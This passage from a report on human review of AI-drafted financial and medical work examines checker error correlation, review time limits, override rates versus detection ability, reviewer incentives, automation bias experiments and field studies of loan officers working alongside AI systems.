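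The evidence is mixed on how much it helps to buy the checker from a different company. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own work. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same statements, and in one test, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two checkers who each miss 40% of errors, that would reduce the number both miss from 9.9 to 8.9. Lu and colleagues' set-up is closer to the pension letter, because their checkers marked another model's work. However, their models are now old, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different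 companies built them.

Adding more checkers soon stops helping if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. A panel of k judges with an average error correlation of φ is worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 2.6.

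Changing the evidence used in a review may catch more mistakes than changing the model. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can catch its own mistakes if it has a narrower task and looks up the source for a specific claim. For example, the firm could give the same model the meeting notes and ask only whether they contradict the client's recorded marital status. But an adviser and a checker from different companies would both approve the 0.75% charge if they relied on the same out-of-date brochure.

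### Fifty hours for a thousand letters

This section has so far assumed that the adviser has enough time to check every letter properly. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, 1,000 letters take 200 hours. A firm with 50 hours has a quarter of the time it needs, or 3 minutes per letter. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the general condition for having enough time as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each one needs and C is the time available.

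*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory to estimate how many errors a shorter check can find. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the one before. If a 12-minute check finds 60% of errors, κ is about 13 minutes, and a 3-minute check finds about 20%.

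The firm could also spend the full 12 minutes on 250 letters and leave the rest unchecked:

| Use of the adviser's time | Errors found | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes on every letter | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| 12 minutes on 250 letters chosen at random | 6 | 34 |
| 12 minutes on the 250 riskiest letters, if they contain half the errors | 12 | 28 |
| 12 minutes on every letter (200 hours) | 24 | 16 |

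On these figures, a full review of selected letters beats a brief look at all of them if the selected quarter contains more than about 34% of the errors. But the formula probably overstates how much brief checks catch. If it takes five minutes to open the file and find the right notes, a three-minute check will never find the wedding. Naito cites supporting evidence from patent offices, where examiners whose promotions left them less time per application searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones.

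Selection works only if the firm can tell which letters are risky. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested AI tools on six kinds of financial document work. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, a reviewer could skip about half the output and, in 17 of 20 set-ups, keep the remaining errors within 1%. But when the tools summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling correct output from incorrect output. This is another reason for a pension firm to select letters by the kind of case rather than by the tool's stated confidence.

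Selection also leaves 750 letters unchecked. If an adviser signs them anyway, those sign-offs are nominal reviews, and the firm's records should distinguish them from the reviews of the other 250.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Ana and Ben each review 1,000 letters, of which 40 contain an error.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 60% | 24% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 2.5% |
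| Errors corrected | 24 | 9.6 |
| Correct letters changed | 9.6 | 24 |
| **Override rate** | **3.36%** | **3.36%** |
| Errors that pass | 16 | 30.4 |

A manager who looked only at override rates would rate the two reviewers equally, although Ben lets through nearly twice as many errors. The gap could be wider, because a needless change can introduce a new mistake. If half of the needless changes do, Ben adds 12 errors and 42.4 faulty letters go out, more than if nobody had reviewed the letters.

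Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a reviewer's ability from their readiness to intervene. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) applies its measure of ability, d′, to reviewers:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Ana scores 2.58 and Ben 1.25. Telling Ben to intervene more often would raise both of his rates without making him better at distinguishing faulty letters from sound ones.

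The override rate still has some use if the firm knows the error rate from another source. A reviewer can't correct more letters than they change, so if 4% of letters are wrong and a reviewer changes 1%, the detection rate is at most 25%. A low override rate can therefore prove that a review is poor, but a high one isn't proof of a good review. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking both override frequency and the error detection rate.

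### What checking is worth to the reviewer

If the adviser's time is worth £50 an hour, a 12-minute check costs £10. The check lowers the chance of sending a faulty letter by 2.4 percentage points (60% of 4%). If an error would cost the client £28,000, as the misstated fee did, the check saves the client £672 on average.

An adviser who thought only about money would check if a missed error cost them personally more than £417. If the firm traces only one missed error in ten, that threshold rises to £4,167. A client's spouse might learn about a lost pension only when the client dies, perhaps thirty years later, after the adviser has retired. But checking takes time today, when other letters are waiting. Many advisers care about their clients, but a firm that relies on this is asking them to work against their targets.

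Better AI weakens the incentive to check. If only 1% of letters are wrong, a traced error has to cost the adviser four times as much to justify the same check. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it can lead a rational firm to prefer a less reliable system, because people stay more alert when they use it.

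In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved that under any scheme that pays only for accurate output, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. In the pension example, the firm would have to pay £417 per correct letter, or about £410,000 in total, for £10,000 worth of checking, because most letters would have been correct anyway.

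Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers to find them. If 5% of drafts contained a planted error, a bonus of £333 for each one found would make the 12-minute check worthwhile for the reviewer, at a total cost of about £10,000. That cost would stay the same however good the AI became. The scheme only works if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

Even a reviewer who bore the full consequences of every missed error would check less as the AI improved. By Lijo's formula, 12 minutes is the right length for a check at a 4% error rate if a missed error creates about 14 hours more work than one caught in time. If the error rate fell to 2%, the right length would fall to about 3 minutes, and 16 errors would still pass. The better system saves the firm a great deal of time, but clients receive just as many faulty letters. Clients benefit only if the firm checks for longer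 than its own interests justify, or makes errors quicker to find.

### Where the model fails

The basic formula uses a fixed detection rate, but the rate probably falls when errors become rarer, because a sensible reviewer needs stronger evidence to change a letter that is almost certainly right. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule that the evidence needed rises in proportion to the odds that the draft is correct. Those odds are 24 to 1 when 4% of letters are wrong and 99 to 1 when 1% are. If Ana adjusted to this drop in errors, with the same ability and the same view of how bad each kind of mistake is, her detection rate would fall from 60% to about 38%. She would then miss about 6 of the 10 remaining errors, instead of the 4 that the formula predicts. Experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*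 (2026) found a shift in the same direction.

Another assumption is that every error found gets fixed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of those, so 64% of the detectable errors are removed. In the simulation, one flag in five is false, and staff have to spend time on those too.

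The formula also counts every error equally. Suppose 36 of the 40 errors would cost clients £1,000 each and the other four £100,000 each. An adviser who finds 24 of the small ones has a detection rate of 60% but has prevented less than 6% of the harm. Finding only the four large ones would prevent 92% of the harm, with a detection rate of 10%.

Finally, the model assumes that the adviser reviews the last letter of the day as accurately as the first. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found no loss of accuracy over long sessions, so this may be less of a problem than it sounds. But those experts chose their own pace and breaks, which an adviser with forty letters due by Friday can't do.

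## Experiments on people reviewing AI output

The 60% detection rate in the pension example was an assumption. Researchers have often planted errors to measure how many mistakes doctors catch, but have rarely done this with finance staff. The largest study that includes bankers was about whether professionals resist advice that may be discriminatory, which is a slightly different question.

### Lending and hiring with a biased adviser

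In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to lend to or hire (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

The applicants were real people. Months earlier, 528 members of the public had given their details and completed two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they decided how much to repay from a 100-point loan that would grow to 300 points, and they could keep it all. A banker's pay depended on how much a chosen applicant repaid, and a recruiter's on how many sums a chosen applicant got right. On average, bankers earned €4.40 this way and recruiters €6.

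The researchers compared three groups. One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw those of an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Each AI graded the applicants on their characteristics and overall. The professionals knew which AI they had, and in the instructions the researchers told those with the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

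Participants given the unfair AI followed it as readily as the others followed the fair one, but neither group followed its AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, participants picked the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The table compares participants' choices with the AI's recommendations.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
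|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the bankers' choices | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the AI's choices | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Correct sums by the recruiters' choices | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums by the AI's choices | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals who worked alone did no better than random selection. Having an AI did not improve the choices of the others, who would have earned more by following it. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated, though, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 applicants and held none back for testing.

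People often ignored the AI's advice, but it still changed who got the loans and jobs. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women after the researchers controlled for the applicants' other characteristics. With the fair AI, that tendency disappeared, but German professionals still favoured Germans. The discriminatory AI made people less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less clear because the researchers' two accounts differ. Their detailed analysis found that it reduced the bias against men overall and created a bias against women among male professionals. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports a bias against women in general.

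In the conference paper, the researchers conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The term fairly describes how often the professionals rejected the AI's advice, but doesn't mean they reviewed it well. They rejected almost half of the strongest recommendations, whether or not the AI discriminated. Their overrides neither removed the bias nor improved the results, though a manager might see an override rate of 45% as a sign of independence.

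Asking the professionals would not have revealed this. Those who used the discriminatory AI rated it no less fair than the others rated theirs, and professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A bank that asks its loan officers how much they rely on a system may therefore learn little about how often they follow it.

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each. Most saw themselves as representing their employer. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and one said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Some also wanted the AI to explain itself, to reassure them about their own decisions rather than to check its recommendations. Interviews with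 13 volunteers can't show how common these views are, but they suggest why a warning about discrimination might have little effect on someone who thinks the employer has already settled the matter.

The study is more basically limited as evidence about sign-off because the professionals had only a table of characteristics and no files to open. Even the most diligent could not discover that a fact was wrong, whereas the adviser with the pension letter can go back to the meeting notes.

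### Planted errors in professional work

Experiments in which accountants, advisers or compliance officers review AI-written text with planted errors are hard to find. Most research on auditors and AI is about how much auditors trust it. In one experiment, described by the Illinois accountants' society (ICPAS, 2026), auditors assessed a client's discount rate, the rate used to convert future income into a value today. A valuation specialist always advised them, correctly, that the client's figure was aggressive, and only how much AI was used to reach that conclusion varied.

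Auditors who feel that their AI skills are inadequate defensively discount good advice that rests on AI, according to Gies College of Business (2026). They therefore risk rejecting sound work, which would raise their false alarm rate. In the experiment, some auditors first wrote about their weakest professional skills, which were often digital ones. As a remedy, the researchers tested self-affirmation, a short exercise that reminds people of their strengths. The experiment did not measure how many mistakes such auditors would catch in unsound work.

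More direct evidence may come from two experiments proposed by Holmstrom and Peters in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?* The experiments would test whether automating part of an audit makes auditors less motivated and their later judgements worse.

Accounting researchers planted errors in files before AI systems began writing such files. In *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (1994), Robert Ramsay found that audit managers were better at spotting conceptual errors, while the auditors below them were better at spotting mechanical ones. If the same is true of AI drafts, a firm that moves all its review to senior staff might catch more unjustified recommendations but miss more wrong figures.

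The closest parallel to the adviser's letter comes from medicine. Joshua Biro and colleagues, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of them, and only one doctor addressed all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited.

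If the pension adviser did no better than the doctors, about 27 of the 40 faulty letters would reach clients, instead of 16. This estimate is rough because it is based on only twenty doctors and four errors, but it comes from professionals approving drafts that would go out in their own names.

Radiologists have done even worse when an AI gave them a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

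| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion correct | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group made errors on more than half of the cases the AI got wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more advanced trainees were much less susceptible, though it had only 20 participants. Training people to use AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of physicians who had such training and could choose whether to consult the AI. Errors in the AI's advice still made their diagnoses worse.

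Wrong advice can also do more harm than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation in which 223 health professionals were much less accurate when given incorrect AI recommendations than they had been without AI. An adviser who might have remembered the client's wedding when writing the letter from scratch could forget it after reading eight pages describing the client as single.

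Review can work much better than this. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who reviews such a note was usually in the room and knows what it should contain. Many of the mistakes are probably also easy to see, because a misheard word tends to make the sentence read oddly. *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, even for clinicians.

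Lijo found that an AI model reviewing financial drafts caught more errors when it could make more lookups in the source data. Each draft contained one planted wrong figure, such as one from another company or an earlier period. The model caught none of the errors without access to the source data, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 faulty drafts at each level of access and did not include human reviewers, who tire and have deadlines.

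### Automation bias and rare errors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* gives the usual division into commission and omission errors. In a commission error, someone follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when an adviser approves the letter even though their own notes mention the wedding. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them, as when a compliance officer never looks for the sister company because the AI draft does not mention it.

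Better systems can make people less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications and varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the weaker AI. The incentive models described earlier predict that effort falls as the AI improves, and in this experiment it fell enough to outweigh the benefit of better advice.

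*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. Combinations also did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. That supports giving the adviser the parts of the letter where they know more than the system, such as what the client said in the spring, but the argument for human review weakens each time the AI overtakes people at another part.

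Rare errors cause a separate problem, because people miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

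Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that people may miss rare targets because, after hundreds of empty images, they press "no" out of habit and realise their mistake a moment later. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect largely vanished. But Wolfe and colleagues, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), found that it persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves. The volunteers had become more reluctant to report a target, so they missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms. Signal detection theory predicts the same shift in a reviewer who learns that nearly every letter is sound.

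In the 2007 experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback made people readier to report a target, even later, when targets were rare. A firm could try something similar by giving advisers a short batch of letters with many known errors and telling them straight away what they missed. The experiments used pictures of luggage, though, and nobody has shown that the effect carries over to eight-page letters of pension advice.

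### Tested remedies

A reviewer who has already reached a view is harder to sway. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 online participants choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and others had to ask for it. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions under these conditions than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

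For the pension letter, the adviser could write down the client's main circumstances and a provisional recommendation before opening the draft. The adviser could then compare a note saying "recently married" with a letter written for a single client. But the adviser would have to do part of the work that the firm bought the AI system to avoid, and after a few weeks might start copying the circumstances from the same out-of-date questionnaire.

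Prompts that ask people to think harder have a weaker record. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 online participants reviewed AI-written plans and the drafts based on them, such as an analysis of product reviews and a reorganised set of council minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw that carried through to the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

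Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who imagined a changed step accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked. Participants found imagining a changed step more helpful than looking for assumptions, so a firm that asked its staff which exercise to use would probably have picked the one whose users accepted more flawed drafts.

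Even the modest success of the first exercise is uncertain. In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate verdict by more than half compared with clicking "Proceed", yet in the raw figures the participants who did this were the most accurate. In the model, flawed drafts are also easier to judge than sound ones, the reverse of the raw figures, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome backwards. The exercise helped if they made that error and did harm if they didn't.

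Explanations often make an AI's wrong answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. But in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people solving difficult mazes with an AI's help relied less on its wrong answers when explanations made those answers much easier to check. Eight pages of reasons for a pension transfer don't have that effect, because checking them takes as long as checking the recommendation.

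Sources can help people check an AI's answers in a way that explanations do not. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants answered questions with an AI's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. When the AI also provided sources, participants relied less on its incorrect answers. This is encouraging for drafting tools that link each statement to a document. But if a tool linked "single" to the questionnaire, the adviser would find the same word there. To reveal the mistake, the tool would also have to show the conflicting line in the meeting notes.

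The Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that general warnings may achieve little, but a warning about a particular passage shows the reviewer where to look. In a field experiment by Accenture and MIT, 140 research professionals worked with AI text that contained "speedbumps" to make them think more carefully (Fortune, 2024). *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024), the researchers' article, reports that highlighting possible errors and omissions helped people find more of them, and that a moderate amount of highlighting did not significantly slow them down. The benefit depends on highlighting the right passages. Highlighting the wrong ones would draw the adviser's attention away from the mistake, and the adviser might assume that someone had already checked the unmarked paragraphs.

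Accountability helped the students in the simulated flight task when they had to answer for accuracy or overall performance. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the wider research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think more carefully. People do so when they learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they do know, they tend to adopt the view that will please it. A reviewer from outside the sales team who asks about a few letters chosen at random would come close to meeting both conditions.

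### From an hour's experiment to a year's work

In most experiments, participants see far more errors than they would in ordinary work, and repeatedly finding mistakes gives them a reason to keep looking. Ghosh and colleagues planted flaws in three of five plans, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions to Dratsch's radiologists were wrong, whereas the pension firm's system makes a material error in 4% of its letters.

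In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe measured how many more cancers radiologists miss when cancer is rare. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over several months, so that cancers remained rare, as they usually are in screening. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed only 12%. If pension advisers respond in the same way, a firm that tests them with a stack of mostly faulty letters will overestimate how well they catch errors in their normal work.

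Other differences could make real reviewers better than experimental ones. A licensed adviser can lose their career over a bad transfer, while the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study stood to lose only a few euros. The adviser has also met the client, whereas participants in most experiments had never seen the case. An adviser who is unsure can phone the client or ask a colleague, which few experiments allow.

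Advisers could get better or worse at reviewing over time. Over several months, an adviser might learn that the system tends to use old questionnaires and start checking the questionnaires first. Dell'Acqua's recruiters showed some learning of this sort, since those with the weaker AI got better at working with it. But an adviser might instead notice that the last 200 letters were fine and stop opening the notes. Dratsch's radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions before researchers began testing them with wrong ones, and an adviser could see that many in a morning.

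The largest gap in this evidence is that the experiments don't reproduce a real workload. Participants usually review a handful of cases with no queue, so taking longer over one doesn't delay another client. To reproduce the adviser's week, an experimenter would have to make participants review forty letters by every Friday for months, with four faulty letters hidden in every hundred. It would be easier to run that test inside a firm.

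## Field studies of lenders, advisers and accountants

No published field study of a financial firm seems to have run that test. The closest studies compare people's decisions after seeing an AI's output with the AI's recommendations, and judge the differences by their outcomes. Most are about lending, because lenders eventually find out whether a loan is repaid.

### What loan officers add at a Chinese lender

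At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers made lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020. An AI system then made them alone until mid-2023, when the company brought officers back to work with it. A new 24% cap on interest rates had made it harder to charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and competition was pushing the company towards customers whose prospects were harder to judge from data. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied the loans the company approved in 2024.

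The AI system analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer makes the final decision on every term and must record the reasons and anything new that came up in the meeting.

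Chen and colleagues compared the profit on 18,490 loans, approved by 24 officers, with an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the AI.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | ¥12,109 (estimated) | ¥13,153 |

The officers raised profit by about 9% on average but reduced it on about 43% of the loans. They often overrode the system, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample. The 61% isn't an override rate for all applications, because the company may not keep data on those it turned down.

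The average gain depends heavily on a guess about how much people would have borrowed under the AI's limits. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the AI recommended a limit of ¥100,000 at 15.8%, and the officer approved ¥200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew ¥100,000, and the company earned ¥5,933. They assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much, so they estimate that the AI's terms would have earned only ¥3,491. But the AI's limit would have covered the whole ¥100,000. If the borrower had drawn all of it at the higher rate, the company would have earned about ¥6,982, and the officer's decision would have cost it about ¥1,050.

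Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by showing that borrowing rose almost in proportion to the limit, but officers may have given higher limits to people who wanted to borrow more. The company also rarely loses the money it lends, partly because its collectors put pressure on defaulters through relatives and business contacts. A lender without such methods might profit much less from its officers' generosity.

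The findings on when officers did better or worse are more reliable than the average. Most of them held when Chen and colleagues changed their assumptions, though the pattern was much weaker when they assumed that people would have borrowed the same amount whatever their limit. The table shows how the officer's contribution differed from the contribution on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent.

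| Circumstance | Difference |
|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| Notes are among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance recommended the borrower | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | +0.22 |
| Officer approved the loan in one of the two busiest hours of the day | −0.23 |
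| Officer approved it just before or after a public holiday | −0.39 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | −0.48 |
| Application came through an employee in a remote province | −0.60 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in approvals that day | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.47 |

The first five rows mostly concern private information that the officer had and the AI lacked. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. The pension client's wedding is the same kind of fact. But an officer who has decided to lend more also has more to justify, and lending more raises the estimated gain, so long notes may partly reflect the officer's willingness to lend rather than a better understanding of the borrower.

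Several of the other rows concern working conditions. The company showed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes. An adviser with forty letters due by Friday is under similar pressure.

The row about documents is weak evidence that going back to the sources, a basic piece of advice to reviewers, does harm. The link was no longer statistically significant once Chen and colleagues took all the other circumstances into account. They treat requests for documents as a sign of algorithm aversion, and one officer did tell them that people with over a decade in the job were better judges than the AI. But an officer might also ask for the documents because something looked wrong.

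In July 2024 the company began giving the default rate on officers' loans the same weight as the number of approvals when evaluating them. It had not explicitly considered loan quality before. The change is close to the Financial Stability Board's suggestion of rewarding reviewers for good decisions. The results were mixed. According to Chen and colleagues, the gain on loans with notes about family support rose from 0.20 to 0.79 points, and the loss on loans to people from the officer's own province shrank from 1.57 to 0.31. But the loss in busy hours rose from almost nothing to 0.60, and the loss when officers were behind their colleagues also grew. A plausible explanation is that the policy gave officers a reason to use what they knew, but no extra time to do so. The company also separated the lending department from the one that brings in applications at around the same time, so the policy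 may not account for all of these changes.

### Knowing when to disagree

A reviewer with no private information can still notice that an algorithm's reasons are inconsistent with each other. In *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications, human evaluators worked with an algorithm. They had either a little or a lot of information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, a better result than the average across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

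Tian Lu of Arizona State University, one of the researchers, explained the result in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake. They were most likely to correct mistakes when the algorithm's output seemed contradictory, for example, if it recommended refusing a loan and listed the applicant's excellent repayment record among the main reasons.

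Seeing the reasons made evaluators' disagreements better targeted, though not much more frequent. A manager who watched only the override rate would have missed the improvement, just as Ana and Ben's manager missed the difference between them. The corrections mainly kept good borrowers from being wrongly refused, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who later defaulted.

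Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. When evaluators and the algorithm simply judged cases differently, they disagreed more, but the combined decisions were no better. ASU News introduces the study as a case for "a little skepticism", but Lu more specifically credits "sensitivity to inconsistency". A bank that told its loan officers to be more sceptical could get more overrides and no benefit.

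The researchers varied whether evaluators saw the reasons, but Lu does not describe them varying whether those reasons conflicted. Cases with visible contradictions may therefore have been easier to correct because of something else, such as an obvious mistake in the applicant's data. This makes showing the reasons the better-tested part of the advice.

Whether explanations help may depend on what else the evaluator can see. Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators did best with both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. Their decisions became more accurate and showed less gender bias. This may help reconcile the lending results with the laboratory finding that explanations make people accept wrong answers, because evaluators with a full file can check an explanation against it instead of relying mostly on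 whether it sounds convincing.

### Who is allowed to change the result

People who spot a contradiction need the authority to act on it. Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta tested the effect of that authority in *Machine + Man* (2020), an early field experiment on trade credit (an arrangement that lets a supplier's customer pay later). All the lenders received recommendations from the same kind of automated system, but half had more freedom to depart from them. On average, the lenders with more freedom reduced their credit risk further, especially with private customers that had no social media accounts. The system probably had less information about those customers.

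This is good evidence that authority matters, because the researchers changed it deliberately instead of comparing firms that had chosen different rules. It is weaker evidence about current AI, because trade credit is short-term and tied to a sale of goods, and later systems can collect much more data on obscure customers. The Zhejiang lender's officers still seemed to benefit from private information in 2024, when working with a system that used 20,000 variables, but that advantage could shrink.

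In many German banks, the staff who meet customers have little authority over lending decisions. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes a traffic-light system based partly on scores from credit agencies. Green applications are approved, red ones are refused, and yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who examines them and decides. Front-desk staff can see the score and help the applicant fill in the form, but they can't change a green or red result except in special cases.

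One adviser recalled parents on parental leave who seemed unable to get a mortgage. The adviser spoke to a caseworker, who found the drop in income understandable and said to process the application manually. The parents benefited from human judgement only because the adviser asked. By the institute's own description, humans make the decision mainly in the yellow cases, although a credit risk expert told the researchers that "at the end of the day, it's humans who make the decision".

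Most of these systems follow fixed if-then rules rather than using modern AI, and some of the employees interviewed did not know which kind their bank had. The institute found that nobody inside or outside the bank had a complete view of the process. Its interviews show how banks divide authority, and why a firm that says people are involved in lending needs to be asked which people and in which cases. They do not show whether the analysts made good decisions on yellow cases.

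### Better advice or more persuasive advice

A bank that puts a human adviser's name on AI advice may be improving the advice or just making customers more willing to follow it. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

The researchers measured quality using 24 loans whose outcomes they already knew. They asked 27 experienced bankers to assess ten of these loans each. For each loan, the bankers made a recommendation, saw the AI's risk estimate and then made a final recommendation. The researchers had trained the AI on more than a million past loans, and it predicted defaults with 73% accuracy in tests.

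After seeing the AI's estimate, the bankers still departed from its recommendation 30% of the time. Their final advice was about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice, but with so few bankers, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2. The study shows no sign that the bankers improved the advice. They had little chance to, because they had the same seven facts about each loan as the AI, spent about a minute on it and, unlike the officers in Zhejiang, could not speak to the borrower.

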